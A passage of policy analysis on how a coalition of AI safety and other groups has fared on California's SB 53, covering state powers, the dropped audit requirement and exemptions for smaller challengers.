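The alliance has been strongest on the powers of the states. The groups opposed the June draft after reading its wording, and those that had not joined the June letter later signed a demand for a floor. The alliance has been weaker on audits. SB 53's sponsors kept supporting the bill after legislators cut the audit requirement, though two of them, Encode and Secure AI Project, later asked the Senate to make audits compulsory nationwide. The sponsors could reasonably accept a weaker law and keep campaigning for a stronger one, but they had not yet made audits a condition of their support.

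Competition measures have fared worst. SB 53 helps challengers mainly through its exemption below the revenue threshold. Safety groups did not have to give up anything to keep that exemption because they were focused on the largest laboratories. A bill that gave challengers a right to buy access to incumbents' models or chips would be a harder test. Safety groups would have to decide how much extra risk to accept for the sake of competition, and antimonopolists would have to decide how many security conditions to accept in return.
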